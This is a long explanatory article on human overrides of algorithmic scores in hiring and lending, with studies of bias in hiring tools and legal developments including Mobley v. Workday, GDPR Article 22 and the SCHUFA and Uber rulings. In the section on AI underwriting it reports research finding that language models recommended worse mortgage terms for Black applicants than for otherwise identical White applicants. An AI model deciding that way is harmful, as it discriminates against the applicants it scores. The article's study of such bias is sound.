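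They also compared applicants whom managers passed over and then hired in a later month with the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Applicants rated green or yellow stayed 12% to 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. Greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, which could be due to chance. This comparison is closer to a direct test of the managers' choices, though applicants still available later may not be typical of everyone they passed over.

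A manager might choose someone who will leave sooner but do better work. Hoffman and colleagues had data on hourly output for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that exceptions raised it. But this was individual work with one main task, and the hiring managers generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues expect managers' private impressions to be more useful in complex jobs, and they cite research in a skilled service profession where managers' discretion over performance management was valuable.

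The study is strong evidence that these managers made too many exceptions, but it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake. In *The Hiring Revolution*, an interview on the website of the consultancy Analysis Group, Hoffman notes that the pattern varied among managers and recommends that firms guide managers' judgement rather than remove it.

### When lenders know more than the model

The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a randomised experiment with suppliers who lend to other businesses by letting them pay later for goods. For *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) worked with a company that gives these suppliers a credit score for each customer. Its neural network predicts whether the customer will pay on time, and the system then recommends how much credit to offer. In late 2018, the researchers gave about half of 428 suppliers a slider for raising or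 lowering the recommended amount, with instructions to use it to apply their own expertise and private information.

According to the 2019 working paper, suppliers with the slider departed further from the recommendations but didn't lend more overall. Over the next two months, they had a 13% larger reduction in payment defaults than suppliers without the slider. The working paper counts any overdue loan as a default, so many of these customers may have paid eventually. Costello and colleagues found the improvement mainly among private companies with no social media accounts, about which the model presumably had little information. The slider made no detectable difference for listed companies or for private companies on social media.

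Some suppliers had kept notes on their customers. In one note, a customer promises to pay eventually because the supplier had offered generous terms from the start. A supplier who knew the customer might believe this promise, which the model would probably miss.

When many suppliers were competing for a customer, the slider led to worse payment. But suppliers with the slider also had a 68% larger increase in orders, so they may have accepted some late payment to win business. The model predicted only whether customers would pay on time, so an override that led to late payment could still have been right for a supplier that also cared about sales.

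Suppliers without the slider could already depart from the recommendations to some extent, so the experiment compares more discretion with less. Two months is a short time to judge a loan portfolio. The researchers hadn't registered their comparisons between types of customer in advance, which makes the social media result less certain than the overall one. Costello also sat on the credit-scoring company's advisory board.

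In contrast, *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found that loans chosen by an algorithm made 10.2% more profit than loans chosen by human underwriters and had 6.8% lower default rates. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the humans did worse on risky and complicated ones. This casts doubt on the traffic-light system's assumption that people handle difficult applications better.

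The two experiments tested different things. In car lending, humans replaced the algorithm, while the suppliers started from the model's recommendation and adjusted it where they had reason to. A loan officer could be a worse underwriter than the model and still improve its decisions with a few facts that it lacks. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found a pattern that fits this at a company that lends to small businesses. Loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when decisions drew on more "soft" information, which is hard to record as a number, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. So a difficult application is a good candidate for an override if the officer has learned something about the borrower, but difficulty alone isn't a good reason to expect him to do better than the model.

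How loan officers approach the AI's advice may matter too. In the field experiment that Arizona State University describes, encouraging them to question its recommendations made their decisions fairer and more accurate.

### Gender balance with recruiters, AI and both

Overrides can also change who gets considered for a job. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where Kaya works. For each vacancy, an AI system recommended 100 candidates from a database of CVs. Recruiters could look through the list and then search for more candidates, or ignore it and run their own search. They then contacted about 20 people.

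Kaya and Bogers calculated the shares of women and men in the database who were selected, then divided the women's share by the men's. A ratio of 1 means that women and men had the same chance of being selected, and 0.8 means that a woman's chance was 80% of a man's. For the AI alone, they calculated what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had simply contacted the candidates at the top of the list.

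| Who chose the candidates | Women's chance relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone, all vacancies | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who ignored the AI's list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.854 |
| – candidates they took from the list | 0.791 |
| – candidates they found afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and AI together did better than either alone, but much of the apparent benefit may come from the mix of jobs. Recruiters decided for themselves when to use the AI's list, partly according to the industry and how hard the vacancy looked. The AI's own ratio was slightly higher for the vacancies where they used the list (0.710) than for all vacancies (0.699), so it must have been roughly 0.68 where they ignored it. That is a gap of about 0.03 with no recruiter involved, and the gap between recruiters who used the list and those who didn't is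 only 0.04.

The comparison between recruiters and AI on the same vacancies is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, the AI alone would have produced a ratio of 0.710, while the people the recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.854. It isn't clear how the recruiters raised the ratio. Kaya and Bogers suggest that they may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps unconsciously, but Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos and gender in its search results.

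The ratio measures balance, not how good the choices were, and Jobindex doesn't know who got the jobs. More balanced lists did no worse on the nearest available check, which is whether candidates responded positively when a recruiter contacted them. The ratio also compares women and men across the whole database, not just those qualified for a particular vacancy, so some of the imbalance may reflect which jobs employers were advertising.

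### Comparing the combination with the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 laboratory experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, humans and AI working together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone, but 0.64 better than humans alone.

The result depended on whether the human or the AI was better to begin with. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that where humans were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, adding a human made its results 0.54 standard deviations worse. This fits the override condition, since a more accurate AI leaves fewer mistakes to catch and more right answers to spoil. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the losses were in decisions, while combinations did better at creating content.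 It also notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect either way.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by the same group, covers generative AI and found much the same thing. Across 1,955 results, humans working with AI beat humans alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that allowed the comparison, they fell short of the better of the two, human or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. This shortfall is larger than in 2024, but both estimates are uncertain enough that it may not have grown.

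Results varied greatly between studies, so these averages are a poor guide to any particular tool. "The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because an employer often doesn't know in advance which is better. But the findings undermine a common argument for human review, that people and AI catch each other's mistakes, because in decision tasks the combination did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

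### Why override records mislead

An employer or lender with a new scoring tool will probably look at its own records before it looks at research. The obvious figures to check are how often staff override the tool and how those cases turn out. Both figures are easy to misread because the cases staff override aren't a random sample.

An override rate of 2% could mean that the tool is accurate and staff check it carefully, or that they approve everything without checking, like the manager in the ICO's case study who glanced at the red candidates. A rate of 30% might come from staff who know a lot about the applicants or from staff who favour their friends.

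Outcomes can also mislead if the lender compares them with the wrong alternative. Suppose loan officers approve 50 applicants whom the score would have refused, and four of them default. That is 8%, compared with 5% for the lender's other borrowers, so managers might tell the board that overrides are increasing losses. But the alternative was to refuse all 50 and earn nothing from them. If the lender earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $5,000 on each default, it gains $23,000 and loses $20,000, for a net profit of $3,000. One more default would have turned that into a $2,500 loss, so 50 cases are weak evidence either way.

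Overrides can hide some of a score's value, just as hiring only the top scorers can. Among the workers in the job-test study who had already left, greens had stayed only 12 days longer than yellows. But those yellows were applicants whom managers had chosen to hire. If managers picked the most promising yellow applicants, the gap between all green and all yellow applicants would be wider than 12 days.

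When an officer refuses someone the score would have approved, the lender can't see whether that person would have repaid. The lender could approve a random sample of these applicants to find out. It could also randomly choose which applications the score alone decides and which an officer may override, then compare profits between the two groups. The comparison must include every application in each group, because looking only at the overridden ones would again leave refusals with no outcome to check.

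### A human in every decision, or in none

The job-test study weakens the argument for having a human decide every case. Letting hiring managers freely overrule a test that predicts how long people stay will probably make hiring worse if the managers know little about applicants beyond a CV and an interview. There may still be good reasons to involve a person, such as hearing an applicant's objection or taking responsibility for the decision, but an employer shouldn't expect this to make its decisions more accurate.

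The suppliers with the slider improved on a sophisticated model when they could use what they knew, which is evidence against removing people from the decision entirely. At Jobindex, automatic contact would have left women with a noticeably smaller share of the opportunities. Overrides are also the easiest way to handle circumstances the designers hadn't planned for, such as those of the parents on leave.

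Lenders and employers can also limit overrides without banning them. A lender can invite overrides for a particular reason, as the slider's instructions did, and ask the officer to record what the model didn't know. An employer can cap the number of exceptions each manager may make, so that managers save them for the cases they are surest about. Hoffman and colleagues mention theoretical work in which such a cap is sometimes the best policy.

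The manager with five employees is in a different position, because nobody has shown that the chatbot's ratings are any good. The case against overrides depends on having an accurate score that people might make worse, and the evidence that formulas beat experts comes from checking both against outcomes. The manager may well be biased, and her 3 may be no better than the chatbot's 2. But the studies give her employer no reason to presume the 2 is correct unless she can prove otherwise.

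## Unequal outcomes and who is liable for them

An employer that can't show whether its scores are right may still have to explain why they favour one group over another. American courts have long treated such favouritism, even when unintended, as a separate wrong from deliberate discrimination. The federal government is now trying to narrow that doctrine, while job applicants are relying on it to sue a maker of hiring software.

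### Disparate treatment, disparate impact and the four-fifths rule

*Disparate treatment* is intentional discrimination, such as rejecting an applicant because she is Black. *Disparate impact* arises when an employer applies the same rule to everyone, but it excludes one group much more than another without a good enough job-related reason.

The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. Duke Power required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to how well people did the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled that good intentions didn't save the requirements. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. A case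 that gets past the early stages now has three steps:

1. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If it does, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

For the first step, American agencies have a rule of thumb based on selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who get through, and

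impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 between a group's selection rate and the highest group's rate is a sign of *adverse impact*. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.40 / 0.60, or 0.67, so the tool fails the rule.

With few applicants, a low ratio may be due to chance, so analysts also check for statistical significance:

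z = difference in selection rates / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p is the selection rate for both groups together, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. If z is at least 1.96, a gap this large would arise by chance less than about 5% of the time. In the example, z is 2.8. If the tool had recommended three of five White applicants and two of five Black applicants, the ratio would still be 0.67, but z would be only 0.6.

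Failing both tests is a reason to investigate and can be evidence in court, but the tool may still be legal if the employer can justify it at the second step. Passing shows only that the tool excludes the groups at similar rates, not that it works well.

### How pooling hides adverse impact

The largest study of these ratios in practice, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants played short online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a "recommend", and employers were likely to reject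 the rest without a person looking at them. The score therefore measured how closely an applicant's play resembled that of current employees, not how well the applicant would do the job.

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes comfortably. The researchers' overall ratio for Black applicants, which they averaged across positions, is 0.84 and also passes. Earlier research by pymetrics staff had reported pooled results and found no problem.

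The picture changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, which they argue is how the federal guidelines were meant to work.

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with adverse impact against the group | Group's applicants who applied to at least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 18.5% |
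| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 30.7% |

The exact figure for Black applicants is 10.62%, or 82 of the 772 positions with enough data to test. If the models for these 82 positions had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have been recommended. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants, who were far more numerous, is 29,320.

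Pooling can hide a gap in two ways. The simpler one is that opposite gaps cancel out. Suppose a tool recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for one job, then 50 of 100 White applicants and 60 of 100 Black applicants for another. Over both jobs the rates are 55% and 50%, so the ratio is 0.91. The higher rate for the second job doesn't help the Black applicants for the first, who may have had no interest in the second.

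A tool can also fail for every job and still pass overall. Suppose it recommends 80% of White and 60% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs, and 40% and 30% for office jobs. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.75 for both types of job. But if White applicants split evenly between the two and 90% of Black applicants apply for warehouse jobs, the overall rates are 60% and 57%. The ratio rises to 0.95 because a larger share of Black applicants applied for the jobs that were easier to get.

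A vendor that reports one ratio for all its clients combined may be accurate and still mislead an employer about that employer's own vacancies. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the official guidance for New York City's bias audit law seems to allow this pooling.

When hundreds of positions are tested, some will appear to show adverse impact by chance, and the researchers corrected for this. Without the correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants. A bigger weakness is that only about 40% of applicants gave their race. Bommasani and colleagues think the missing data makes their totals too low, because it left many positions with too few people to test.

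The data end in December 2022 and record recommendations, not hires. A recruiter could have advanced some of the rejected applicants, though people in experiments have tended to follow biased recommendations when candidates were closely matched. Tools that read CVs may behave differently from games. Bommasani and colleagues also had no data on job performance, so they can't tell whether employers could have justified the models.

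The study shows that leaving race out of the data is not enough to prevent unequal outcomes. The games contained no names, addresses or schools, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it.

### Repeated rejection by a shared scorer

When one recruiter misjudges an applicant, another may judge her differently. That is less likely if both recruiters' employers buy scores from the same vendor.

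Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten pymetrics positions were recommended for none of them. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this is about 21 people. A more reliable figure comes from the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, about 10% of whom were recommended for none. By a rough calculation, only about 3% would have been rejected for all four if the decisions had been independent and each position had the average rejection rate of 41.8%.

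The overlap arose because twelve of the games were the same for every position and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly because she was ill or misunderstood the instructions would carry those results into every application for most of a year. In some cases the overlap was complete, because more than one employer used the same model, as happened with 42 models. Someone who applied to two of those employers would have got exactly the same score from both.

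Repeated rejection isn't necessarily a mistake. Ten careful recruiters working independently would also all reject someone with none of the skills for any of the jobs. The researchers couldn't measure applicants' quality, so they can't say how many of the people rejected everywhere would have done well.

The researchers tested whether these were people whom no model would recommend. They sampled 1,000 applicants and ran them through 495 of the models, with usable results for 939. Each of the 939 received a recommendation from at least 52 models. So the people in the sample who had received no recommendations might have succeeded if they had applied elsewhere, but they couldn't have known where. In a more realistic simulation, where people applied only to positions that shared applicants with those they had chosen, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of no recommendation below 0.1%,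 compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections were about as common as they would be if each company had decided independently. The comparison is loose, because the jobs were entry-level, the outcome was a call from the employer, and the researchers had to decide which fictitious CVs counted as the same person. But it suggests that the clustering comes from the shared scorer rather than from hiring in general.

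Discrimination law offers little to someone who is rejected everywhere for reasons unrelated to race, sex, age or another protected trait. Each employer can say that it turned down one applicant for one job. None of them sees the other rejections, and only the vendor has the data to find the pattern.

### Bias in AI underwriting

Lenders can discriminate in both of the ways that employers can, and recent evidence on AI includes an example of each.

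*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested language models from three companies on real mortgage applications, varying the applicant's stated race and credit score. The models recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for White applicants with otherwise identical applications. The gaps were widest for people with low credit scores and for riskier loans. When the researchers told the models to make unbiased decisions, the approval gap disappeared and the interest rate gap shrank.

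Because only the race had changed, this looks more like disparate treatment than disparate impact, even though no person intended it. A lender could reduce the problem by not telling the model the applicant's race, though a name or address might still suggest it. The results of correcting the model by instruction are encouraging, but they come from models that developers have since replaced, so a lender would have to test the instruction again on its own model and applications.

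An instruction to ignore race is less effective when a seemingly neutral fact causes the problem. Massachusetts made this kind of allegation against Earnest Operations, a student loan company that agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to reduce the risk of unequal harm to non-White and non-citizen borrowers, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports that Earnest's models helped determine who was eligible, on what terms and at what price. The process also included "knockout rules", which reject an application automatically, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025).

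One of the disputed inputs was the cohort default rate, the share of a college's former students who default on their loans. Suppose two graduates have the same income and have never missed a payment, but one went to a college where many former students defaulted. She gets a lower score because of their defaults. If Black and Hispanic students are more likely to attend such colleges, the input will lower their scores as a group. It may also help predict default, which is presumably why a lender would want it. The second and third steps of the legal test are meant for this situation. The lender must explain why it needs the input, and the other side can propose a substitute.

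Besides its allegations about AI, the state objected to how Earnest supervised its manual overrides, according to National Law Review's *Massachusetts AG Settles Student Loan Lender AI-Based Fair Lending Violations*. Earnest settled, so the state never proved its allegations in court. The company agreed to set up a detailed governance structure for its models and, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG Reaches Settlement With Student Loan Company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025), to report regularly to the state on its compliance.

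### The employer's duty and the vendor's

An employer is responsible for how it selects people, whether it designed the test or bought it. According to a National Law Review alert on AI hiring, employers can't assume that automation shields their decisions from challenge. But the vendor often holds the training data, validation studies and records of changes to the model, so an employer may have to defend a score in court without the documents that would explain it.

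The manager who got five ratings from a chatbot has far too few for a significance test. But if 200 managers at her company did the same, the chatbot would have produced 1,000 ratings, and a tendency to mark down older staff could have cost many of them their bonuses. The company would be answerable for that, but it might struggle to find the cause because its HR system lists 200 different managers as the raters.

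*Mobley v. Workday* is a test of whether the software vendor is liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says companies using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. One rejection arrived at 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no human had read his application (Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*). He sued Workday in February 2023, though he had never applied to work there.

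His lawyers argue that Workday acts as the employers' agent, and federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer. A recruitment consultant who rejects applicants on a company's behalf does part of the employer's job, and the argument is that a company whose software does the same is in the same position. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed this theory to proceed. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that she dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination and rejected the idea that Workday was an employment agency. She hasn't decided whether Workday was an agent or whether its software discriminated.

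In May 2025, she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have joined. In June 2026, she let claims under California law continue even for people who live and applied outside the state, because they alleged that the scoring came from Workday's operations in California (Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*). In September, the applicants asked for wider class status. They argue that the case is too expensive and complex for people to bring alone (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*).

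Workday replied on 10 November 2026 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. The company says it is a software vendor and made none of the decisions. It argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. It also says applicants report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't.

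This last argument is a good reason not to assume that AI caused every quick rejection. But most applicants for a popular job are rejected anyway, so similar stories from both sets of employers don't show that the features made no difference to older people's chances. Showing that would require rejection rates by age, and Workday says the data handed over in the case don't include ages. Both motions are due for a hearing on 9 March 2027.

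The agency question resembles the one about the scorer of record. If recruiters form their own view of each applicant, Workday is right that it doesn't make the decision. If they read only the top of the list, as employers sometimes do without admitting it, the software has made the decision for most applicants. The answer may well differ between employers, which would help Workday argue against one large class action but wouldn't support its claim that it never decides.

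### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has since stopped pursuing such claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026).

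On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department went further when its Office of Legal Counsel concluded, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the EEOC's guidelines on the subject are unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid it. The office cites *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of a fire department promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others and the city feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself illegal discrimination.

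The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intent, and it would change all three steps of the test. Applicants would have to show from the start of the case that the specific practice caused the gap in outcomes. Employers would need to show only that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests would count as job-related unless they were arbitrary. Applicants would also need specific evidence of an alternative that works equally well.

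Defenders of the doctrine reply that Congress put it in the statute and that the Supreme Court has accepted it for decades. In Black Enterprise's *DOJ Deems EEOC Protection Against Worker Discrimination Is Unconstitutional* (2026), Stacey Young, a former lawyer in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, argues that discriminatory outcomes don't always come from open hostility and that requiring proof of intent would let much more discrimination go unchecked. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims but warned that liability based only on statistical gaps would raise serious constitutional questions.

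The worry about race-based decisions applies to AI. A vendor whose model has an impact ratio of 0.75 could raise Black applicants' scores until the ratio passes, which would treat individuals differently because of their race. But the vendor could instead drop an input that adds little to the prediction, or train several models and, among those that predict equally well, choose the one with the smallest gap. Searching for alternatives is much easier with software than with a written exam, so the third step of the existing test is more useful for AI than it was for Duke Power.

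A focus on intent also works better for judging a prejudiced manager than for judging a model. Pymetrics and its clients could have ended up excluding Black applicants for 82 positions without anyone there wanting to. An applicant who received only a rejection email would also struggle to show which feature caused the gap, or to describe a better model, before seeing any of the vendor's data.

The change would also weaken one of the few legal reasons to check whether a hiring score works. Mondaq's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Title VII Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* explains that federal guidelines from 1978 require an employer to do a validation study if its selection procedure has an adverse impact. If any plausible score counts as job-related, an employer can defend it without comparing it with anyone's job performance.

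Federal policy on lending has moved in the same direction. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the "effects test" from Regulation B, arguing that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't authorise claims based on impact alone. The amended regulation took effect in July 2026.

### What employers and lenders still have to answer for

The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind judges or private litigants. Employers can still be liable for disparate impact because the opinion lacks the force of law, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), although they will probably use its arguments. The 1978 guidelines have not been rescinded. The opinion also doesn't cover age discrimination, the claim the 15,000 applicants have joined against Workday. In July 2026, Judge Lin refused to let the company immediately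 appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

Some states, including California, Illinois and New Jersey, have written disparate impact into their own employment law, and several also have separate rules on automated decisions. Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest after the executive order, partly under its own consumer protection law. A company that hires or lends nationwide therefore still has good reason to calculate its impact ratios for each position or loan product.

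With less federal enforcement, more depends on rejected applicants bringing cases themselves. There have been few lawsuits over AI hiring tools so far, and experts quoted in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest this is partly because many applicants don't know an employer used AI on their application.

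## Where the law draws the line between advice and decision

Discrimination law applies whether a person or a model turned an applicant down. Several other laws apply only if the score played a certain part in the decision, so an employer that calls its tool "decision support" may also be claiming that those laws don't apply. European and British data protection law and California's rules depend mostly on what the human did. Newer EU laws on consumer credit and platform work, and laws in Colorado, Connecticut and New York City, depend more on how much the score counted. The EU's AI Act depends on what the system is for.

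### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), set out three conditions, all of which must hold:

1. There is a decision about a person.
2. It rests solely on automated processing, which includes *profiling*, the automated evaluation of traits such as someone's reliability or performance at work.
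3. It has legal effects for the person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

The CJEU reads the rule as a prohibition, although it is worded as a right, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. The prohibition does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

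The contract exception is the most useful one for employers. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to make a shortlist. A manager with five employees to review would struggle to make the same argument. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening the exception so that a company could use it even where a person could have made the decision. Consent is a weak basis at work because few employees feel free to refuse.

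### When the score is itself the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her its data on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

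If SCHUFA was right, OQ had no way to get the information that people are entitled to about Article 22 decisions. SCHUFA wouldn't have to provide it, because it hadn't made the decision. The lender might have to, but couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. A German administrative court noticed this gap and asked the CJEU whether the score itself could count as the decision.

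The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit. It found the word "decision" broad enough to cover the result of a credit calculation, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect on OQ was significant because, according to the German court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Under a narrower reading, companies could avoid Article 22 by having one calculate the score and another act on it.

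The CJEU applied the word "solely" in Article 22 to the calculation of the score, in which no person took part, rather than checking whether a loan officer had considered OQ's application. It used the bank's behaviour only to judge how much the score mattered. So a loan officer's signature doesn't take the score outside Article 22, but a practice of lending to a fair number of people with low scores could.

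The judgment doesn't set a threshold for when a score counts as a decision rather than advice. The ruling depends on a factual finding about how closely banks follow the score, and another credit agency could argue that its own clients follow its scores less closely (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The CJEU's reasoning was about applicants with low scores, so the relevant figure is the share of those applicants who are refused. The overall rate at which decisions match scores can be misleading. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 600 score above its cut-off and 400 below. It refuses 390 of the low scorers, and 200 of the high scorers for other reasons. Its decisions match the score in 790 of the 1,000 cases, which could suggest that the bank uses its own judgment, but it refused 97.5% of the low scorers.

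The judgment's implications are less clear for a company that does its own scoring. The CJEU stressed that three parties were involved, and a lender that calculates its own scores can explain them, so the gap in protection doesn't arise. A court would then probably go back to asking whether a person had really considered the application. Hiring software is a harder case. It also involves three parties, and Workday's argument that its customers make the decisions closely resembles SCHUFA's. But SCHUFA keeps its own records on people and sells scores to many lenders, whereas a software vendor often processes data on an employer's behalf. When it does, the employer, not the vendor, would normally have to comply with Article 22.

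### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

More often, a person did look at the case, and the parties disagree about whether that was enough. The leading example comes from Amsterdam, where drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola.

Uber deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which ended their work through the app. Its software used dozens of rules to look for suspicious patterns. According to Uber, a specialised team then investigated each case, and two of its members had to agree before the company closed an account. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that the district court accepted Uber's description in 2021 and found the human involvement meaningful.

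The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers in April 2023. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* says that Uber's internal protocols told staff to consider facts beyond the software's findings, but that Uber didn't explain how staff had influenced these decisions. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond. It concluded that Uber hadn't shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation that Fountain Court Chambers quotes. Uber also didn't make clear what qualifications its reviewers in Kraków had (AI Incident Database).

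The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court thought made real human intervention plausible enough. The court didn't need to decide whether the interview had been fair or the accusation true.

Both courts applied Article 22 to the same arrangement. The district court accepted a description of how the team worked, while the appeal court expected evidence of what the team's members had done in each case. An employer with a well-written review policy could meet the district court's standard but not the appeal court's.

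In two related cases decided the same day, drivers sought information about how Uber and Ola matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability of fraud. The Court of Appeal granted most of these requests, but held that the right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), Ljubiša Metikoš, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even if a person takes the final decision, and notes that Austria's regulator had taken a broader view in 2020. On the Dutch reading, a company that proves it had a real reviewer also avoids this duty to explain the algorithm. The driver whom Uber had interviewed lost his claim for information too.

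A Dutch court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply with the appeal ruling, according to Personnel Today. The Dutch data protection authority has also fined it €825 million over suspensions and deactivations between 2018 and 2022. The authority found that a computer had sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre). Uber disputes this and says people reviewed every permanent deactivation. It also says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*. A separate collective claim in the Netherlands alleges that Uber's automated fares and ride allocation also breach Article 22 (Rechtspraak).

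### Britain and California define human involvement

The UK has kept the distinction but changed its consequences. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government can add detail by regulation. The new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026.

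British law now allows most decisions of this kind, even significant ones. An employer may reject applicants automatically if it tells them about the decision and lets them respond, contest it and have a person intervene. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The recruiter in the ICO's case study, who glances at the candidates marked red before rejecting them, may be acting lawfully if her employer provides these safeguards. But an employer that believes she makes the decisions probably won't provide them.

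California's privacy regulations have the most practical definition. They apply to technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it. A person counts as involved only if she

- knows how to interpret the output and use it in the decision,
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

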